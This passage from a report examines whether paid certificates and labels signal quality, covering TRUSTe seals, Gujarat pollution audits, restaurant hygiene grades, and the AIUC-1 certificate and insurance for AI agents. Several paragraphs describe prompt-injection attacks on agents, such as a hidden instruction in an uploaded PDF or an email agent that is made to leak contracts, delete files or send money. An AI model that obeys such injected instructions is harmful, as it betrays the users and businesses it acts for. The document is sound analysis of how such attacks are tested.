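Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. About one trustworthy site in 590 held TRUSTe's seal, compared with one untrustworthy site in 264, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

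Sites that seek certification tend to be complicated, which gives them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with web forms or downloads. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant. The gap's size also depends on which sites he counted. Across all 1,554 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 2006, including many outside the main sample, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

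Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people that the party making it least wants, as when sick people are the keenest to buy life insurance. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. A site that sends junk mail may gain much more, and it will apply if buying the seal is easier than changing its behaviour.

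TRUSTe's seal was easy to buy. Some of its rules repeated what federal law or the credit card networks already required, and it relied largely on sites' descriptions of their own practices. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, his earlier summary of the research, that certifiers are paid for each seal they issue but not for rejecting an applicant.

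Visitors should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that it survived because some visitors learn slowly. Reputable companies founded the scheme, and the trust they earned for the seal helped the less reputable sites that joined later. None of the 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, and the untrustworthy share rose unevenly to 3.4% by January 2006. But he judged the early members by their later behaviour, since he had no record of what they did in 1998. He therefore can't distinguish sites that were bad when they applied from sites that grew careless once they had the seal (moral hazard).

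TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool and not an authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme and that a third was on its customer list because of a database error. Without those three sites, about 5.1% of certified sites would still be untrustworthy. The objection about SiteAdvisor is stronger, because TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't limit how much email a site sent or restrict software downloads, so a site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But few visitors who saw the seal on a registration form would have known that, just as few of IBM's customers knew what the certificate left out.

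### Why BBBOnLine may have done better

BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but its requirements were stricter. An applicant had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules. Local staff could check an applicant more closely than a central office that relied on forms. Industry sources told Edelman that this detailed evaluation explained the better result.

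The explanation is plausible, but the result is uncertain because it depends on only three bad sites. If sites with the seal were as trustworthy as other sites, a sample of 287 would contain three or fewer bad ones about 7% of the time. When Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, his estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, though this wasn't statistically significant either.

Strictness also limited the scheme's size, which suggests that a certifier funded by applicants' fees can be strict but may stay small. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 privacy seals in all, and then closed the programme to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau also ran a reliability seal, which had about 50,000 members and involved less scrutiny of each. Edelman found these members somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal.

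### The pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how auditors were chosen for polluting firms and measured the effects. Edelman and the critics of the Common Criteria could not run such an experiment.

Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants there to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile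 plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Officials suspected that the audits were unreliable but "had no proof", as one of them told the HKS Case Program (2016).

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

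- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

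Near the end, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. For particulates, an air pollutant, they looked at how many readings fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it). The last row gives the share of readings within the limit across all pollutants, as implied by the paper's estimates.

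| | Old system: auditors reported | Old system: rechecks found | New system: auditors reported | New system: rechecks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. They often chose figures just below it, presumably to avoid suspicion. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the particulate readings show that some auditors still understated pollution.

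Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants on the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers also measured pollution at plants from both groups about six months after the last audits, whether or not the plants had submitted reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, gives this as a 28% fall.

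Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's behavior, which gave moderately polluting plants less to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants, or cut off their electricity or water, in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading was only slightly over.

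The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimated effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the same plants had records of violations. Plants under both systems also knew the audit dates in advance and could run cleaner on those days. This would affect what auditors measured, but it can't explain why rechecks differed from the reports so much more under the old system than under the new one.

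### Which part of the reform worked

Each plant on the new system got random assignment, the central pool, the rechecks and the accuracy bonus together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test them separately, and they thought some would do little alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no rechecks could keep the money and still write a false report. With rechecks but no random assignment, plants would choose whom to hire, so auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid less than the cost of the work would have to skip some of it.

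There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the rechecks. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants on the new system but not at the other plants. The bonus probably helped, but it began at every plant on the new system at the same time, so another change that season could have contributed. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants on the old system, perhaps because they realised those plants might be rechecked too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

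Gujarat adopted part of the reform in January 2015. The regulator's software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But by 2019 the state had not introduced the on-site rechecks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, suggests that the reason may have been a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The 80% reduction was for a system that included rechecks, so it may not apply to Gujarat's. Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the reform but made no changes.

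The national government went further in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules requiring auditors to be assigned to projects at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and their list of auditors' duties still mentions audits that a project's owner assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for not requiring anyone to publish the audit reports, so people living near a plant may never see them.

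### Conditions for an honest certificate

Nobody has tried Gujarat's system on AI agents. Under it, sellers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, an independent body would assign each product to a laboratory at random, and a second laboratory would repeat some of the tests without warning. Anthropic, by contrast, chose and paid the firm that tested auto mode. If a product is complex and takes time to learn, the same laboratory might have to test it for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors. The Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had estimated benefits of $7,300, though the researchers consider both figures far from definitive. Testing an agent would probably cost much more.

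Random assignment wouldn't help if the laboratory tested for the wrong thing. In Gujarat the law set the pollution limits, whereas makers of security products help write their own targets. The certificate's users or their representatives should therefore decide what the test covers. Publishing the laboratory's name and full report would let outsiders find gaps like the one in IBM's certificate. The certifier must also be able to refuse or revoke a certificate without losing the income it depends on, and buyers or regulators must act on bad results. Even honest audits had little effect on Gujarat's moderate polluters, who could expect only mild penalties.

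A security test also differs from a pollution reading because attackers can study a certified product and look for whatever the test left out. Smoke doesn't react to being measured, so if a recheck ten days later gives a very different reading, the auditor is probably at fault. Anderson and Fuloria describe high-security locks that met American standards for resisting one method of opening them, though most could be opened easily by methods the standards didn't cover.

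New attacks make it harder to pay laboratories for accuracy. Suppose a laboratory finds that 1% of injections succeed against an agent, and a month later a second laboratory finds 20%. The first may have been lax, or the second may have used an attack that was unknown at the time of the first test. The second laboratory could repeat the original attacks to check the first laboratory's honesty, then try new ones to see whether the certificate is still accurate. Murdoch and colleagues recommend recertifying payment terminals whenever criminals' abilities advance, because by the time a terminal's certificate expires, the manufacturer has probably stopped making that terminal. Agents change faster than terminals, so they may need new tests more often.

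## AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents tied to insurance

A certifier such as TRUSTe earns the same fee whether or not the sites it certifies are honest. If it also had to pay when a certified product caused a loss, it would have a reason to test properly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, applies this idea to AI agents by offering a certificate called AIUC-1 and arranging insurance for the agents that pass. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) when the company launched that insurance matters because "it creates financial incentives to reduce the risk".

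### What AIUC-1 requires

According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, AIUC developed the standard with researchers from MIT, Stanford and the research organisation MITRE. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, earned the first certificate and helps write the standard's requirements for voice. AIUC can revise the standard every quarter. AIUC included the July 2026 release in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

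Only six of the 51 requirements in that release are for outside testing of how the agent behaves. Most of the others are for safeguards, policies, plans and records.

B001, the requirement that deals most directly with prompt injection, calls for adversarial testing at least once a quarter and a process for fixing what the tests find. It doesn't specify how many attacks the tester should try, whether the attacks must adapt to the agent's defences or what attack success rate is too high. AIUC must apply some pass mark, since sellers get the certificate only if they pass. Fieldguide, which sells AI software to audit firms, says the tests cover attacks such as a malicious instruction in a PDF uploaded by a client.

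AIUC-1 also requires sellers to filter inputs before they reach the model, restrict the agent to approved tools and services, and cap its transactions. The restrictions and caps are hard limits of the kind David C recommends. But AIUC-1 makes two stronger limits optional: human approval for sensitive actions and a sandbox for running code. An email agent with permission to read contracts and send messages could leak a contract using only approved tools, so human approval might be the only one of these limits that would stop it.

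Under requirement B003, sellers must control the release of technical details that could help attackers, and one of its examples is limiting public disclosure of "performance metrics". A seller could reasonably read this as advice not to publish its attack success rates. Anthropic's detailed system cards would fit poorly with that advice.

### Who tests the agent

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The seller first identifies and fixes gaps in its safeguards. AIUC then attacks the agent as it runs in production, and an outside auditor examines the seller's controls. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says that it reviews the assessment and issues the certificate itself. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter.

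The auditors mainly examine the company's own practices. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, another auditor, says auditors must also review production code, configuration and logs, but this doesn't involve attacking the agent.

Sellers choose their auditor, and the price depends partly on that choice. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that auditors who compete for repeat business may examine the evidence less closely, as has happened with older certificates. He also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify. A seller could therefore certify a cautious version of its product that few customers use, much as Microsoft did with Windows NT.

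The arrangement avoids one weakness of the Common Criteria, because AIUC runs the attacks itself and a seller can't look for a more lenient laboratory. But AIUC is a young company that needs customers, and its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). If AIUC certifies agents built on Anthropic's models, Mann has an interest in the result.

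ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. If one category consisted of 417 independent injection attempts and all of them failed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.7%. The real limit is probably higher, because Mindgard says that many of the scenarios are variations on the same attack. The scenarios are also modelled on past incidents, so the results may not show how well an agent would resist an attacker who studies it. Mindgard adds that human testers usually try attacks beyond the scripted ones, but it sells testing services and so isn't a neutral source.

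### What buyers see

The seller receives a certificate, a badge for its marketing and a full audit report. A buyer who sees only the badge learns that the agent passed, but not by how much. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

Quarterly tests are frequent compared with older schemes, but a certified agent could still switch models and run for weeks before its next test. AIUC itself recommends that banks reassess an agent when its model changes. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a failed quarterly test, so buyers can't tell whether a seller with a badge has failed one and is still fixing the problem.

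*Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Lovable, which makes software that writes other software, became the first coding agent platform with an AIUC-1 certificate. Another holder is Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site whose enquiry agent runs on ElevenLabs' platform. Companies that build on that platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, but their own tools and permissions still need testing. AIUC likewise told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a bank has set up a particular agent properly.

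### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

Many buyers already ask sellers for one of two older documents, neither of which requires anyone to test an agent by attacking it. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's general security controls, under rules set by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages its use of AI.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
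|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | An agent and the controls around it | How a company manages AI | A company's data security controls |
| Attacks on the agent | Yes, by AIUC | Not required | Not required |
| Frequency | Tests every quarter, audit every year | Yearly checks in a three-year cycle | Usually once a year |
| Who oversees the auditors | AIUC | Outside accreditation bodies | AICPA |

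A company could satisfy an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor on prompt injection by listing it in its risk register, naming a manager to deal with it and reviewing the entry each year, even if its email agent obeyed every hidden instruction it read. The certificate would still be accurate, because it covers the company's management and not the agent.

The older schemes have better rules about who may certify. *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a separate standard summarised by iTeh Standards, sets requirements on impartiality and conflicts of interest for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC accredits its own auditors, and no outside body accredits AIUC. A buyer who wants a certifier bound by independent rules therefore has to accept a certificate that, unlike AIUC-1, doesn't test the right thing.

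HITRUST, a rival certifier, has drafted a requirement that sellers test their own AI systems before deploying each new model, and at least once a year. This timing suits agents better than a fixed calendar, but sellers do the testing themselves.

### Who loses money if the test is weak

Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Its founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money.

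That reply is weaker because AIUC apparently doesn't pay the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as an underwriting agent that designs and sells policies for a licensed insurer, such as Beazley. The insurer pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission on the premiums. Part of that commission may depend on how large the claims are.

Suppose AIUC sells policies with premiums of $2 million a year, keeps 15% as commission and gets another 5% if claims stay low. If an attacker hijacks one agent and causes an insured loss of $3 million, the insurers pay for it, and AIUC loses its $100,000 bonus but keeps its $300,000 commission. These percentages are invented, but under any arrangement of this kind AIUC bears only a small part of the loss. The larger threat to AIUC is that insurers would stop working with it after several bad years. That penalty would be serious but slow, and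 it depends on victims noticing the attacks and making claims.

The insurers stand to lose more, so they have more reason to check AIUC's tests. How much they would lose depends on what the policies cover. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) lists hallucinations that cause financial loss, data leakage and unauthorised advice. An injection that made an agent reveal customer records would seem to count as data leakage. One that made it delete files or send money to a criminal doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. Neither the full wording nor the limit of the ElevenLabs policy appears to be public.

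The seller's own contract could reduce the insurers' loss further. If a policy covers only what the seller owes its customers, and the seller limits that to a year's fees, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, the insurer would owe at most one year's fees for each business customer affected. The insurer, like AIUC, would then lose little money from a weak test.

A policy that Armilla, a start-up, offers through insurers at Lloyd's of London has a different gap. According to The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, Armilla said the policy would have covered a chatbot that promised a nonexistent discount if the bot's performance had fallen significantly below expectations. Applied to prompt injection, such a condition could exclude ordinary failures. If tests had set the expected success rate of attacks at 2%, an agent hijacked by 2% of attacks would be performing as expected.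 Insure Your Agent (2026) gives Armilla's limit as $25 million per organisation, so the condition may matter more to a buyer than the limit.

### Exclusions from ordinary insurance

Start-ups are selling cover for AI, but some established insurers are withdrawing it. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that since 1 January 2026, American insurers have had the option to use standard wording to exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI from general liability policies.

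This exclusion probably has little effect on losses from prompt injection, which more often involve stolen data or money than injury or property damage. Cyber and crime policies are more relevant, but Chubb, a large insurer, warns that their wordings vary considerably. It advises buyers to check what counts as a covered "security failure" when AI contributed to the loss. An insurer might argue that nobody breached the network, because the attacker only sent an email and the agent acted within its permissions. A crime policy might cover an employee deceived by a fraudulent instruction but may not specify whether software can be deceived. Some insurers are clarifying their terms in the customer's favour. In September 2026 Beazley confirmed that its cyber policies apply when AI contributes to an attack, according to Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026).

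The reasons for the exclusions also cast doubt on insurers' ability to judge security. In *Warning* (2026), a podcast from the law firm Barclay Damon, Kelly Geary says that insurers lack the data to price AI risks or to tell a company which steps would make it a good risk. If insurers don't know which agents are secure, buyers can't find out from the premiums, so Grigg's objection applies to insurers too.

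That could change as claims accumulate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems against auditable standards, so that insurers have a basis for setting prices. It also recommends that Congress prepare public support for disasters that hit many policyholders at once. One injection that worked on thousands of copies of the same agent could be such a disaster, and a certificate wouldn't spread the risk if every copy had passed the same test. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence".

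### The record of cyber warranties

The closest precedent for AIUC's insurance is the cyber warranty, which sellers of conventional security products have offered since 2014. The seller promises to pay the customer if its product fails to prevent an attack, so in theory the warranty signals quality.

Woods and Moore's *Cyber warranties* analysed 15 warranties and found that they transferred little risk to the sellers. Most covered only repairing or replacing the product. Others covered some of the customer's costs after an attack, but their exclusions and conditions varied too much for buyers to compare them. The paper concludes by questioning whether warranties can work as signals "when narrow coverage means vendors accept little risk" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *On Cyber Warranties*, 2020).

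*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) treats the warranties as a voluntary experiment in making sellers liable. Malware News reports that about a quarter of products that protect computers and phones came with a warranty by then. Woods found that warranties may signal higher quality, with more satisfied customers, but he didn't think they moved risk away from the customer. Both can be true if better companies are more likely to offer warranties, or if warranties reassure customers. Woods also worked for Coalition, which sells cyber insurance and so competes with warranties. Coalition tells buyers that a seller of online software can remove a warranty when the subscription comes up for renewal.

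The warranties were still useful, because sellers could limit their potential payouts only by writing down what their products couldn't do. Buyers who read these exclusions learned something that the advertising left out. AI insurance could be useful in the same way if sellers published their policies. A buyer would learn more about an agent from a policy that excluded losses from indirect prompt injection than from a badge.

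Cyber insurance is only limited evidence that insurers make their customers more secure. Its policies contain specific security requirements less often than cyber warranties do. Insurers can also ask about security before they sell a policy, as Kvist expects them to do with agents, but that works only if they know which measures reduce losses. According to Geary, insurers were slow to adapt to hacking and changed their policies only after losses had begun.

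### Government standards and the December auditors

NIST, the American standards institute, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but its published AI frameworks are voluntary guidance, and it doesn't certify products against them. Its main contribution to testing for prompt injection so far has been a classification of attacks, which AIUC-1 suggests as a starting point for B001. AIUC-1's July 2026 text still refers to the 2023 edition of that classification, although NIST replaced it in March 2025. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, has the skills to attack agents and took part in the research on Gray Swan's contest, but it doesn't give commercial agents a certificate that buyers could look up.

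Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to meet standards of robustness and cybersecurity. It requires protection against inputs designed to make a model fail. These could include prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it. The Act leaves the details to technical standards. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions. Sellers of most high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. An ordinary email assistant usually isn't high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't require anyone to test it.

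In the newest commitment, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know those standards. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies hire their own auditors, as in most of the schemes that Anderson and Edelman criticised.

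Whether these auditors will examine prompt injection depends on what the companies ask them to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes assessors who check how a developer ran its own tests from assessors who apply independent methods. The first kind could inspect OpenAI's records of GPT-Red's attacks to check whether the 99.79% resistance rate was accurate and whether the company left out worse results. Only the second kind could find out how the agent handles attacks that OpenAI didn't think of. An audit limited to internal controls might include neither kind of assessment.

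## Public grades and labels: restaurants, connected devices and an AI market experiment

Only sellers that apply and pass get a certificate such as AIUC-1, so buyers learn little about the rest. A public grading scheme grades every seller, including the bad ones. Supporters expect buyers to avoid products with poor grades, and sellers to improve their products to keep those buyers. The best-known test of this idea comes from restaurant kitchens.

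### The Los Angeles hygiene cards

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show viewers dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors had long scored restaurants out of 100, but now they also left a card after each visit, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. The card showed the numerical score if it was below 70.

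Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used inspection scores, sales tax records and hospital admissions to measure the effects. Inspectors visited at random times, so some restaurants got their first card months before others. Those still waiting served as a comparison group for sales. Cities within the county also adopted the rule at different times, and until a city did, its restaurants received cards but could choose whether to display them.

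Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years of the study. Jin and Leslie estimate that most of the rise came from two changes to the county's scoring method, which added about 8.1 and 2.3 points. They attribute 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to compulsory cards and 3.25 points to voluntary ones. The two effects may be close because restaurants in the voluntary cities expected cards to become compulsory there soon.

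Before 1998, a restaurant's sales didn't change when its hygiene score did. Compulsory grade cards then raised sales by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant, and by 0.7% at those with a B. Sales fell by 1% at those with a C.

Where display was voluntary, restaurants with a B or C did about as well as those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers had heard that grade cards were compulsory, so they assumed a restaurant without one hadn't been inspected yet. A restaurant could therefore hide a bad grade without losing business. In theory, customers should treat a missing grade as a bad one, but they can do this only if they know the seller has a grade to hide.

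The cards also changed how inspectors scored restaurants. An unusually large number of restaurants began to score exactly 90, the minimum for an A, most likely because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Higher scores therefore don't prove that kitchens got cleaner, so Jin and Leslie looked to hospital records for better evidence.

### The dispute over hospital admissions

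In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison and estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut food-related admissions by about 20%. They argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole drop, so the kitchens must have improved.

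Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the finding in 61% of the policy debates they identified over whether to adopt restaurant grades. The three researchers had believed the finding themselves and had planned to build on it in a randomised trial in Seattle.

When they extended the hospital records back to 1983 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, they found another explanation. Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in state history just before the grade cards were introduced, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Cases peaked in about 1994 and then fell for years, but Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995 and so missed the peak. Their comparison group also included northern California, which the outbreak had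 mostly not reached.

Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades. Its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues ran Jin and Leslie's model as if the other southern counties had introduced grade cards in 1998, and they found the same "effect" there.

The model also wrongly assumed that outside Los Angeles, food-related illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend, when one was falling and the other rising. With only this assumption corrected, and the original years and illnesses kept, compulsory cards still appear to cut admissions by about 18% compared with the rest of California. The effect disappears when the corrected model compares Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, which had been through the same outbreak.

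Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state, but agreed that the fall wasn't significantly different from the rest of southern California's. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible because southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and the decline began about four years before the cards. The supposed effect also appeared across the region in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors had barely started issuing cards.

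Handan-Nader and Ho's argument is stronger. The cards may still have prevented some illness, but the records are too noisy to show whether they did. Los Angeles hospitals admitted an average of only 213 people a year with salmonella in the late 1990s, and one outbreak can change that number far more than a modest improvement in kitchen hygiene would.

The findings on scores and sales still stand, since Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine them and offered no evidence against them. But the hospital records were the strongest evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. Without those records, the original study shows that customers favoured restaurants with an A and that inspectors gave higher scores, some of which were probably generous, but it doesn't show that eating out became safer.

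### Grades in other cities

Evidence from restaurant grading is mixed. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015) found that grades in New York improved restaurants' compliance with hygiene rules but had little effect on sales. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), which examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so the grade couldn't help anyone choose between them. It also found that a New York restaurant's score didn't predict how clean it would be later.

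Los Angeles may have moved in San Diego's direction. The share of its restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project (2015). Either cleaner kitchens or easier grading could explain the rise.

How prominently a grade appears also matters. For *Digitizing Disclosure* (2020), Dai and Luca worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. An earlier summary of the study reports that this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. When Yelp added a warning message to the pages of the lowest-scoring restaurants, purchase intentions fell by a further 9%, even though the pages already showed the scores. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to receive a second one, which suggests that some improved their hygiene.

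### Security labels for connected devices

Shoppers can't see whether a camera or router is secure, just as diners can't see into a restaurant's kitchen. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency introduced a four-level security label for connected devices in 2020. At the first level, the maker declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no shared default password and receiving security updates. At the second, it also declares that it followed secure design practices. At the third, an approved laboratory checks the software for known weaknesses, and at the fourth, it tries to break into the device. The label is compulsory for Wi-Fi routers and voluntary for most other products.

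The number of labeled products is weak evidence of whether the scheme works, because makers of secure devices have the most reason to apply. The rule for routers is a fairer test because it applied to makers of both secure and insecure routers. Researchers could compare how often attackers took over routers before and after the rule, as long as they checked for the kind of regional trend that misled Jin and Leslie.

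The American equivalent, the Cyber Trust Mark, has barely started. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the rules for this voluntary label on consumer wireless devices, which has a single pass-or-fail level. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026), the FCC chose UL Solutions, a large testing company, to lead the programme, but paused it in June 2025 over the company's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China. The FCC notes that another of the label's administrators withdrew that August. UL Solutions stepped down in December.

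Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, had argued that the FCC could simply require UL to test devices outside China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026). The agency instead named a new leader, the ioXt Alliance, on 13 April 2026 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). The programme was still not final at that point, two years after the FCC had adopted the rules (FCC, 2026). The mark therefore can't yet show whether labels affect prices, purchases or security, but the delay shows that finding an examiner everybody trusts can take longer than the life of several AI models.

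### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people use labels when they choose between AI systems. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions in three sets of ten. Participants judged whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for each right answer, and learned the result every time.

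A good system was right 90% of the time and a poor one 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. New systems replaced the old ones after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

Three groups of 50 saw only the systems' names. Three more groups of 50 also saw whether each system had high or low accuracy in earlier tests. Every good system had a high label, but so did the third of poor systems that did well in tests and badly on the real task, so only a low label showed for certain whether a system was good or poor. A final group of 30 faced nine poor systems and one good one, but also saw a rating of each system's training data, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

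The value of the labels follows from these numbers. If six systems are poor, the four good ones and two of the poor ones have high labels. Somebody who picks from those six gets a good system two times in three, and is right (2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 15%) = 65% of the time. The same calculation for each group gives:

| Poor systems out of ten | Right answers when choosing blindly | Right answers when choosing a high label |
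|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. A typical participant should therefore always use the AI systems when three are poor. When six are poor, the participant should use them only if they are labelled, and when nine are poor, only if the good one can be identified.

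People handed over fewer decisions when more systems were poor, but they adjusted far too little. Across the groups with and without accuracy labels, they handed over about 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Thirty rounds of feedback barely improved their estimates.

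Accuracy labels, a form of partial disclosure, had no significant effect on how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. In each set of ten decisions, the labels added about 1.2 right answers when three systems were poor and about 0.8 when six were. The 0.8 gain almost made up for the doubling of poor systems. With nine poor systems, the gain was only about 0.3, which could be due to chance.

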